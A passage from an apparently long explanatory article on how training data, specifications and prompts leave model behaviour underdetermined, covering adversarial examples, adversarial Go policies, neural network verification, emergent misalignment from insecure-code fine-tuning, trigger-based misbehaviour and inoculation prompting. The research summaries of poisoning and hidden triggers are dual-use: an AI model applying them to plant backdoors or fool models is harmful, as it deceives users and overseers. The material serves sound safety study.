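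This also limits how well combining several models protects against crafted inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The average had an error rate of 91.1% on digits crafted against all twelve and 87.9% on digits crafted against one of them. An attacker who has no access to a model can train a similar one and use it to craft inputs. However, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a study by Katzir and Elovici which found it nearly impossible to tell reliably whether a given crafted image will fool an unseen model. This matters less to an attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one to work.

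### Go programs that lose to weak play

Go programs have similar weaknesses, even though a Go position can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

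The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without help from a computer. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo trained against the attack and found that the core weakness remained.

We call a network wrong about an altered photograph because people see something else in it. In Go, the rules determine the winner of every finished game, so KataGo certainly made losing moves. The specification of a win was complete, as was the reward in CoinRun. But KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and two copies of a strong program are unlikely to reach the odd positions that Wang and colleagues' programs aimed for.

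Several of the explanations above fit this case poorly. A player places one stone at a time on a board of 361 points, so an attack can't add up thousands of invisible changes. Transfer to other Go programs again suggests a shared cause, which could be self-play, the programs' similar design, or both. Adding examples was enough in CoinRun and MicroPy, but nobody was then searching for new failures. The same defence failed in Go, where an opponent can look for a related position that the added games don't cover.

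## Adding constraints, counterexamples and proofs

Besides adding training examples, developers can require a model to treat certain inputs alike, or they can forbid certain outputs over a whole range of inputs. The effect of such a constraint depends largely on which inputs it covers.

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind proposed testing models for violations of a specification, training them to satisfy it, and proving that they do. They define a specification as any relation that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, even if it covers only part of the task. For example, a specification might require that a small change to an image not change the network's answer.

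### Searching for violations

A held-out test estimates how often a model fails on typical inputs, while a search looks for the inputs on which it fails. Kohli and colleagues built two kinds of search for agents trained by reinforcement learning. One looks directly for situations in which the agent earns little reward. The other trains a second model on the agent's experience to predict which situations are likely to make the agent fail, then tests the agent in those. In minutes, these methods found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

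Some failures occurred in ordinary-looking situations. Agents navigated mazes as well as people on average, but they never reached the goal in certain very simple mazes, even after the researchers removed many of the walls. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, so the average score did not reveal these failures.

A search that finds no counterexample is some evidence that a model is robust, but not proof, because a better search might find one. Kohli and colleagues report that many networks seemed to resist weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy against stronger ones. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore only an upper limit on a model's robustness.

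### Altered copies and built-in symmetries

In data augmentation, developers add particular altered copies of the training examples, such as photographs shifted by a few pixels, and train the network to give them the same output as the originals. They hope the network will also do this for altered copies of other images, but the added examples don't guarantee it.

The four-bit table shows how augmenting the training set differs from imposing a general rule. Suppose the developer knows that the last two bits should not affect the output. The twelve examples cover every input that begins with 00, 01 or 10, so changing the last two bits of any example produces another input that already has a label. Augmentation therefore adds no new examples, and sixteen functions still fit. If the developer instead considers only functions that ignore the last two bits, the four unseen inputs must all have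 the same output. This requirement rules out the fourteen patternless functions but leaves two sensible rules, "exactly one" and "at least one".

Developers can build some requirements into a network so that they hold for every input. Suppose a model f gives a score to a square image x, and R turns the image by 90 degrees. The developer can replace f with the average

g(x) = (f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)) / 4.

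Turning x by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms, so g gives the same score to all four orientations of any image, including random noise. Training cannot break this rule, so nobody has to check it afterwards.

A symmetry constraint may be wrong for the task. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit reader that ignores such turns can't tell the two apart. Even a correct constraint may not determine whether a network recognizes a bird by the bird itself or by the background. Shifting the photograph sideways moves the bird and the water behind it together, so a network that relies on the water can satisfy the constraint perfectly.

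### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds the requirement that every image close to a training example should have the same label as the example. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error on the examples small. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average over i of [max over δ of J(θ, x_i + δ, y_i)],

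where J is the error and δ is a change of at most ε to each value in the image. The inner maximum finds the most harmful permitted change to each example, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the error after that change. Each training step therefore begins with an attack on the current network.

For a model that computes a weighted sum, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst allowed change to the input exactly, so training has to make the score large compared with the total size of the weights. For a deep network, developers approximate the worst change with a few gradient steps. If they use ten, each training update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The search may also miss the worst change, so training doesn't guarantee that the requirement holds even for the training images.

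Requiring a model to withstand small crafted changes to its inputs can conflict with accuracy. Suppose one reading matches the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases. Another 1,000 readings are very noisy, each with an average of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A model that adds up the noisy readings is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each reading by 0.2 can reverse all the averages, leaving the model right only about 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong reading is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours the second model, which is about five percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues used an example of this kind in 2018 to argue that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues would call the first model's failure under attack structural.

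Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The training lowered a large network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

Later methods did better with larger networks and millions of artificially generated training images, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that resisting attacks takes more data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 74% under attack on the same benchmark, three percentage points above the previous best. They estimated that even much larger networks and training sets would not get past about 90%. In a small test, people did no better than about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the attacks had changed the picture so that it no longer fit its label. For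 those images the added requirement is wrong, because meeting it means giving the old answer for a picture that now shows something else.

A network that satisfied the requirement around every training image could still fail after a different kind of change, such as a rotation or a new background. Similarly, the Go programs trained against one attack still had their core weakness.

### Counterexamples as new examples

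Adversarial training looks for counterexamples close to the training examples, but developers can also add counterexamples that are farther away. They find an input on which the model violates a requirement, work out the correct output, add the pair to the training set, and train again. This worked for the program that counted symbols, where the researchers could check every list afterwards. However, each counterexample directly specifies the correct output for only one input. Retraining can also cause new failures, as it did for the networks that sorted lists, so developers have to repeat earlier tests and proofs.

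In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) used counterexamples without retraining their network, which takes a list of examples and writes a short program that fits them. They trained it on about 29 million random programs, then gave it tasks from a synthesis competition. Each task was to find a condition that stays true every time a loop repeats, which helps prove that a larger program is correct.

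A solver generates an initial list of examples from the task's logical specification, and the network writes a program from them. The solver then checks the program, as in counterexample-guided synthesis, and adds a counterexample to the list whenever the program is wrong. This nearly doubled the number of tasks the network solved, without changing its weights.

The network may never find a correct program, so the process isn't guaranteed to end. But any program the process returns comes with a proof that covers every input. The proof applies only to the short program, and the network that wrote it can remain as unpredictable as before. This approach also needs a complete specification of what the program should do.

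### Labels that decide between models

Asking for labels can help where nobody can write a specification. In the four-bit table, a single label for the input 1100 is enough to choose between the two sensible rules. A synthesizer finds inputs like this by comparing candidate programs. With networks, developers can train several models that fit the examples, run them on unlabelled inputs, and ask people to label the inputs on which the models disagree. Researchers have studied this idea since the early 1990s under the name "query by committee".

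The models have to differ in the relevant way, and different random seeds may not be enough for that. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed training the models to disagree. In simplified form, two models f and g minimise

error of f on the labelled data + error of g on the labelled data + λ·(agreement of f and g on the unlabelled data),

where λ sets the importance of disagreement. If a digit's ink colour and its shape both predict every training label, one model can satisfy this by using colour and the other by using shape. A few labels then show which model to keep.

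Choosing images on which the two models disagree can save a lot of labelling. If they disagree on one unlabelled image in a thousand, someone who labels images at random will need about a thousand labels, on average, to reach one that separates them, instead of the single label needed for a chosen image. Where two rules agree on everything the original source produces, as in Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiment, a label for a single edited image can separate them.

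The unlabelled images must include a digit that breaks the usual combination of colour and shape, or no label will help. The networks may also disagree in meaningless ways. Since networks can fit even random labels, one of them could fit the training set and give arbitrary answers elsewhere. The method works only if training still favours orderly functions and finds one close to the intended rule. People also have to know the correct label.

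### Proofs with interval bounds

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one. The simplest method replaces each input value with an interval and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network answers "yes" when x1 − x2 is positive. The difference is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. It is always positive, so the network answers "yes" on every input in this range.

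For a network with several layers, the calculation passes the intervals from one layer to the next. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z, so an interval of [−0.2, 0.5] for z becomes [0, 0.5]. If the lower bound on (cat score minus dog score) is above zero for a photograph of a cat, this proves that no permitted change to the photograph turns the answer into "dog".

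Interval bounds can be much too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. For example, x1 − x1 is always zero, but if x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1], treating the two terms as independent gives bounds of [0.9 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.9] = [−0.2, 0.2]. Kohli and colleagues describe such methods as "sound but incomplete". Any property the bounds prove does hold, but they can fail to prove a property that holds.

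A tool can get tighter bounds by keeping track of formulas. If it records two terms as x1, it can subtract one from the other and get exactly zero. It can also split the problem into cases. For example, suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The sum equals |x|, so it is never above 1, but interval bounds allow a sum of up to 2 because they treat each term separately, and each can be as large as 1. If x is positive or zero, the second term is zero, and if x is negative, the first term is zero. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the correct limit.

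Proving a property of a ReLU network is difficult because there are so many cases. Each ReLU unit is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good tools avoid checking most of these individually, because bounds on the units' values often show that a unit stays active or inactive over the whole input range, or prove the property for many combinations at once.

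Developers can also use the bounds during training, because interval bounds are quick to calculate and gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten them. Kohli and colleagues report that this lowered the provable error rate on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 below the best earlier results. The provable error rate is a proven upper limit on the error rate that any attacker could cause. Testing the model with an actual attack gives a lower limit, so the true rate lies between the two.

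### Rules for avoiding aircraft

The best-known test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

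In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Under one of them, the network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching at high speed. Engineers could write this property because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, whereas a rule about pedestrians would have to refer to pixels.

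Checks of these properties originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Three tools completed all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Some of these trained networks still violated rules that people could state in a sentence. A counterexample may also reveal a fault in the rule, so engineers have to look at what the network did.

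Even the proved properties don't guarantee safety. The rule about an aircraft directly ahead doesn't cover the same encounter at a distance of 1,000 feet. A proof about a network's advice doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because this also depends on how they move and on the advice that follows. In a report on a related competition in 2026, Sasaki et al. distinguish properties of a network by itself from the behaviour of a system in which a network repeatedly reacts to the results of its own decisions. The competition tests tools for the second kind of problem.

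### The size of networks that tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks that range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image network from 2014, while large language models have many billions of weights. The 2025 results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, show that the size of a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

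| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image network for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The tool settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, but some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights, yet the tool did not settle more than a third of the questions about them. Their designers had made them unusually small so that tools could handle them, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The organisers of this test had also made the questions harder than average by removing photographs for which a simple method found a proof or an attack succeeded.

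For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier receives 30 of them. Each test draws the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, then checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. In 60% of cases it doesn't. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so a counterexample may never occur in use. A rewording that the designers didn't generate may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

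Verification tools contain errors themselves. In one set of 50 test cases from 2025, every case had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of the cases and CORA for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. They eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

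This would be useful for vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Competition results are a set of tests, so they can show that a verification tool is usually right, but not that each of its proofs is valid.

### Whether neighbourhoods of examples are a specification

Many of these proofs concern small changes to images from a data set. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this practice "data as specification" and argue that it overfits, because the proofs cover inputs close to known examples and may not cover the new inputs that the network will receive.

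Geng and colleagues use handwritten digits to illustrate the limits of proofs about images near a training image. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 differs from its closest training image by 0.5294 in at least one pixel, but changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel can make the network read it as an 8. So no proof can cover every image within 0.2 of the training image, let alone a range wide enough to include the test image. The largest changes in the 2021 verification competition were only 0.05 for these digits. According to Geng and colleagues, proofs around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

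Certifying a small region around each new image would prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout that region, and that answer can be wrong.

Geng and colleagues propose describing regions of inputs by which units in the network are active. In the earlier example with max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the pattern "first unit active, second unit inactive" describes every positive x, however large. For a digit, they look for units that are active on at least 99% or at most 1% of its training images. An image follows the pattern if all these units are in their usual state. Images with very different pixels can follow the same pattern.

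Of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) followed the pattern, and no test images of other digits did. A verification tool then proved that the network classifies every possible image with this pattern as a 1. These images cover a much larger region than the surroundings of the training images. For each of the other digits, between 71% and 82% of its test images followed its pattern, and in most cases so did a few images of other digits. The tool also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

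The choice of 99% matters because a looser description covers more images, both intended and unintended. When the researchers included only units that behaved the same way for every training image of a 1, the pattern covered 99% of the test images of that digit. But it also covered eight images of other digits, and the network no longer gave the same answer everywhere in the region.

The results on photographs were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 images known to be vulnerable to attacks with small changes. By considering only altered images that followed a pattern, they could prove three of the seven safe against changes ten times as large. Each proof ruled out only one particular wrong class, and the proofs didn't cover the many altered images that didn't follow the pattern.

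The approach avoids one kind of overfitting but makes the specification less independent of the network. The pattern comes from the trained network, so a proof shows that the network's answer is consistent with its own internal state. If a network had learned to judge digits by ink colour, its units would probably separate the colours, and a tool could prove that every input with the "red" pattern gets the same digit. Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, a reasonable, machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. It seems more accurate to say that the pattern describes what this network treats as a 1, which people still have to compare with what they mean by a 1.

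### Properties that nobody stated

Until recently, the competition's standard language for properties couldn't express some known requirements. For instance, the rule that a later stage of cancer should never raise the predicted chance of survival compares a network's outputs for two patients. Ladner and colleagues report that the old version of the language couldn't refer to the same network twice. A new version released in 2026 can, and the competition added tests of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks.

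A more expressive language doesn't help when nobody has thought of the requirement. The designers of CoinRun could have written "reach the coin wherever it is" before training, but only if they had noticed that the coin was always at the end. Proofs have the same limitation, because a network can satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them describes.

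Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and suggest that systems should learn further specifications from people's feedback. But feedback on particular outputs is still a finite set of examples, and it helps most when someone chooses the outputs well. The search for disagreement has an advantage over the other methods in choosing them. If two agents both reach the coin in training but behave differently on an unlabelled level, the difference can draw the designers' attention to the coin's position, even if no one had considered it.

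## Examples, instructions and written rules in language models

The CoinRun agent couldn't take instructions in words, so nobody could tell it to reach the coin wherever it was. People can give a language model instructions like this, and it has learned from so much human writing that it often does what they want even when they leave something out. But the same learning can lead a model to draw conclusions from its training examples that nobody intended.

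### Four sources of a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Each position in the text is an example, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the output. Many kinds of people wrote the text, so a medical question might be followed by a doctor's answer, a joke or another question. The examples show how often each of these occurs, but they don't specify which one a user should get.

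Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. This makes some continuations more likely than others, but the examples cover only a small part of what users will ask.

The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It can contain instructions and a few worked examples, and it often begins with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from an application's developer. A prompt does not change the model's weights. It also lacks anything its writer forgot or took for granted.

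Some developers also write general rules for a model's behaviour and use them in training. A rule can cover far more situations than a list of examples, but people may interpret it differently, and it may conflict with other rules.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt act as a very small training set. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave language models 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could stand for either opinion or topic. The researchers then asked the models to label reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review.

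In tests, the original GPT-3 and a version further trained to follow instructions both strongly tended to classify text by opinion rather than topic. On tasks with pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other, the original tended to use superficial features like shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. The two versions therefore learned different rules from the same examples. On toxic comments, neither version clearly favored one feature over another.

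Si and colleagues also tried to make the models use the less usual feature, such as topic or length. The table shows how often each version did so, averaged over several tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction that names the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
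| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

An instruction had little effect on the original model. It helped the other version considerably, but that version still used the intended feature only slightly more than half the time. The last row is more surprising because eight of the 16 examples contradicted the usual rule, so a learner that discarded every rule with a counterexample would have scored 100%. These models used the examples more as a hint about which familiar task was intended than as evidence for ruling out rules.

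These models are now old. In Si and Zhang's tests, the leading models of 2026 followed whichever rule fitted the examples, even when an altered example made that rule the wrong one. This suggests that examples influence newer models more, at least on simple tasks. But examples that fit two rules still can't show which one the user wants.

### Requirements that prompts omit

Most prompts for applications consist mainly of instructions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements and so permits several valid but inconsistent behaviours. For example, a developer may ask for a friendly travel adviser without mentioning visas. A user planning a trip to China may then get a pleasant itinerary but no warning that they need a visa.

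The researchers collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They took these from existing prompts and by using language models to look for possible failures, and kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers then checked whether the answers also met the other ten.

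In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues describe this as guessing, but the model's default behavior may happen to match what the developer wants. A model that begins every answer with a summary would meet an unstated requirement for one, but it would also write a summary for a developer who didn't want one.

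Such habits can change when a company updates its model. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A 2024 update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that are easy to skim. A developer who hadn't written this requirement down would probably have had no test for it.

Developers can't always solve the problem by stating every requirement in the prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected compatible ones. A method that automatically chose which requirements to include raised performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by over 40%, partly by leaving out requirements the model met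 without being told. Newer models may handle long lists better, but someone still has to list the requirements before the method can choose among them.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning examples leave more of a model's behaviour unspecified than a prompt does, because they affect every later conversation. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

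Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing interesting results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Because the second control used the same code, the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment, which depended on the assistant giving flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it.

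Several rules fit the original examples, including "write insecure code" and "harm people who ask for help". These rules imply different replies to a bored user, and no training example involves one.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. They also trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for wrong answers, without showing it any, and it became misaligned too.

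To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a tool, fitted on pretraining text, that splits a network's activity into separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from text, which would explain how examples about car repairs could affect answers about money.

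### How general the effect is

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice with different random seeds. Two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three others in only one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code lowered alignment in all four models it examined, but these were all large or leading models, so the result is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's.

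Schreiber and Goldstein also saved versions of each model during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task without a statistically significant loss of alignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned to write insecure code after eight of the 40 training steps, and misalignment appeared only later. Two versions of a model could therefore write the same flawed code but differ in how they treated people outside coding tasks, depending on when training stopped.

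Stopping training early is an easy precaution, but it may leave a problem that doesn't show up with ordinary questions. When the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of one model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Harmless examples with unexpected lessons

The training examples don't have to be harmful. In a later study of "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 old American bird names, taken from an 1838 book and no longer in use. The model then answered questions on other subjects in the manner of someone from the 19th century too. The examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the 19th century".

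In another experiment from that study, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Only the questions in those 90 examples asked for an unusual answer format. After training, the model behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and became broadly misaligned. A person who read all 90 answers could also guess whom they described, but no single answer would have alerted someone checking the examples one by one.

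Adding correctly labelled examples can strengthen an unwanted rule. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Two rules fit these examples, "the patch means 7" and "the shapes 0 to 4 mean 7". When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read only 9.8% of them as 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, which ruled out the second rule, and the share read as 7 rose to 60.5%.

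Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 600 examples in which the request included the name Michael and the answer was an old bird name. The model then gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of other questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names raised this to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed mostly normal.

They explain this with a model that has two weights, t for the task (naming birds) and g for the trigger (the name Michael). The 600 examples always contain both, so they require only that t + g be close to 1, just as the two sensors with equal readings fixed only the sum of their weights. The added examples contain the task without the trigger and push t towards 0. With n_p examples of the first kind and n_c of the second, training minimises

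n_p·(t + g − 1)² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·g²,

where a and c penalise large weights and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the added examples resemble the first kind. The minimum is at

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

This is also the strength of the unwanted behaviour in an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael, because such a conversation doesn't involve the task. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name. Suppose a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 and n_p = 5,000. Then g is about 0.03 without added examples and about 0.76 with 100,000 of them.

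The researchers chose these constants for illustration, but the predictions resemble the results of one of their experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, which a copy of the model had written in response to requests that mentioned Michael, under instructions to answer in German. The trained model never answered Michael in German. After they added 100,000 lists from a copy without that instruction to the training data, it did so 72.0% of the time. The formula doesn't explain every result, since enough examples of the first kind sometimes had this effect on their own.

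### A sentence that changes the lesson

Developers can also change what a model learns without changing the answers it trains on. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this with mathematics questions answered in Spanish, all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

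This is probably because a pretrained model can already answer in Spanish when asked. When the prompt includes that instruction, Spanish answers produce little error, so training barely changes the weights that affect the choice of language. The instruction doesn't account for the capitals, so training makes them more likely across prompts.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a similar test in which the training answers were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included a request for brevity, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

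Tan and colleagues also used the method on insecure code. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. An instruction that told the model its code often contained subtle errors also reduced misaligned answers, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Training on answers that expressed odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made the model somewhat misaligned, and adding the sentence about malice reduced this too.

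Adding a sentence to every prompt creates a different training set. The new examples specify answers only for prompts that contain the sentence, so they constrain answers to prompts without it even less than the original examples did. But the experiment still shows that the original answers alone did not determine whether the model would speak Spanish in other conversations.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

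Inoculation may confine a behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers under innocent system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

They also applied the method to the Hitler examples. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with different random seeds and the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction suppressed the Hitler answers in nine copies when there was no system prompt. When the same instruction was used as the system prompt, those nine almost always gave the name Hitler. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave the name and others gave it in up to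 90% of answers. This variation between copies trained with different seeds is an example of underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

Mixing in good examples had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers in a template that looked like Python code, 22.3% were misaligned, even though only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The harmless-looking control from the original study, insecure code for legitimate purposes, also failed in this way. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions that mentioned preparing a class, but to almost none of the usual questions.

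Further training on good examples reduced misalignment more. Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as measured by their ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples and then tested the model with the code template, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned.

A follow-up by Clarke and colleagues suggests that developers should test inoculated examples as part of the full training mixture. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that met a stated criterion but missed its purpose, like program patches that pass tests by deleting a feature. After training only on these answers, with an inoculating instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, slightly more than the 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when such answers made up 20% of a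 mixture with normal ones.

### How written rules enter training

General rules written by developers could in principle settle many of the cases that examples leave open. OpenAI publishes such rules for its models in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. But developers can't build a document into a network as a constraint, the way they can build in a symmetry, so they have to turn the text into training signals.

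In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) name constitutional AI among the methods for training language models to follow written principles. In this method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. A model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers use these judgements as rewards in further training.

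In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model reads the relevant rules and reasons about them before it answers. Another model grades the results, and developers train on those that score well, with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation, which includes the instruction during training so that the behaviour will depend on it.

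Both methods turn a document into a finite set of examples and grades. The model may therefore fail to follow a clear rule in a situation unlike those in training. Where the rules are unclear, the grades depend on how the grading model interprets them.

### Where rules conflict or are silent

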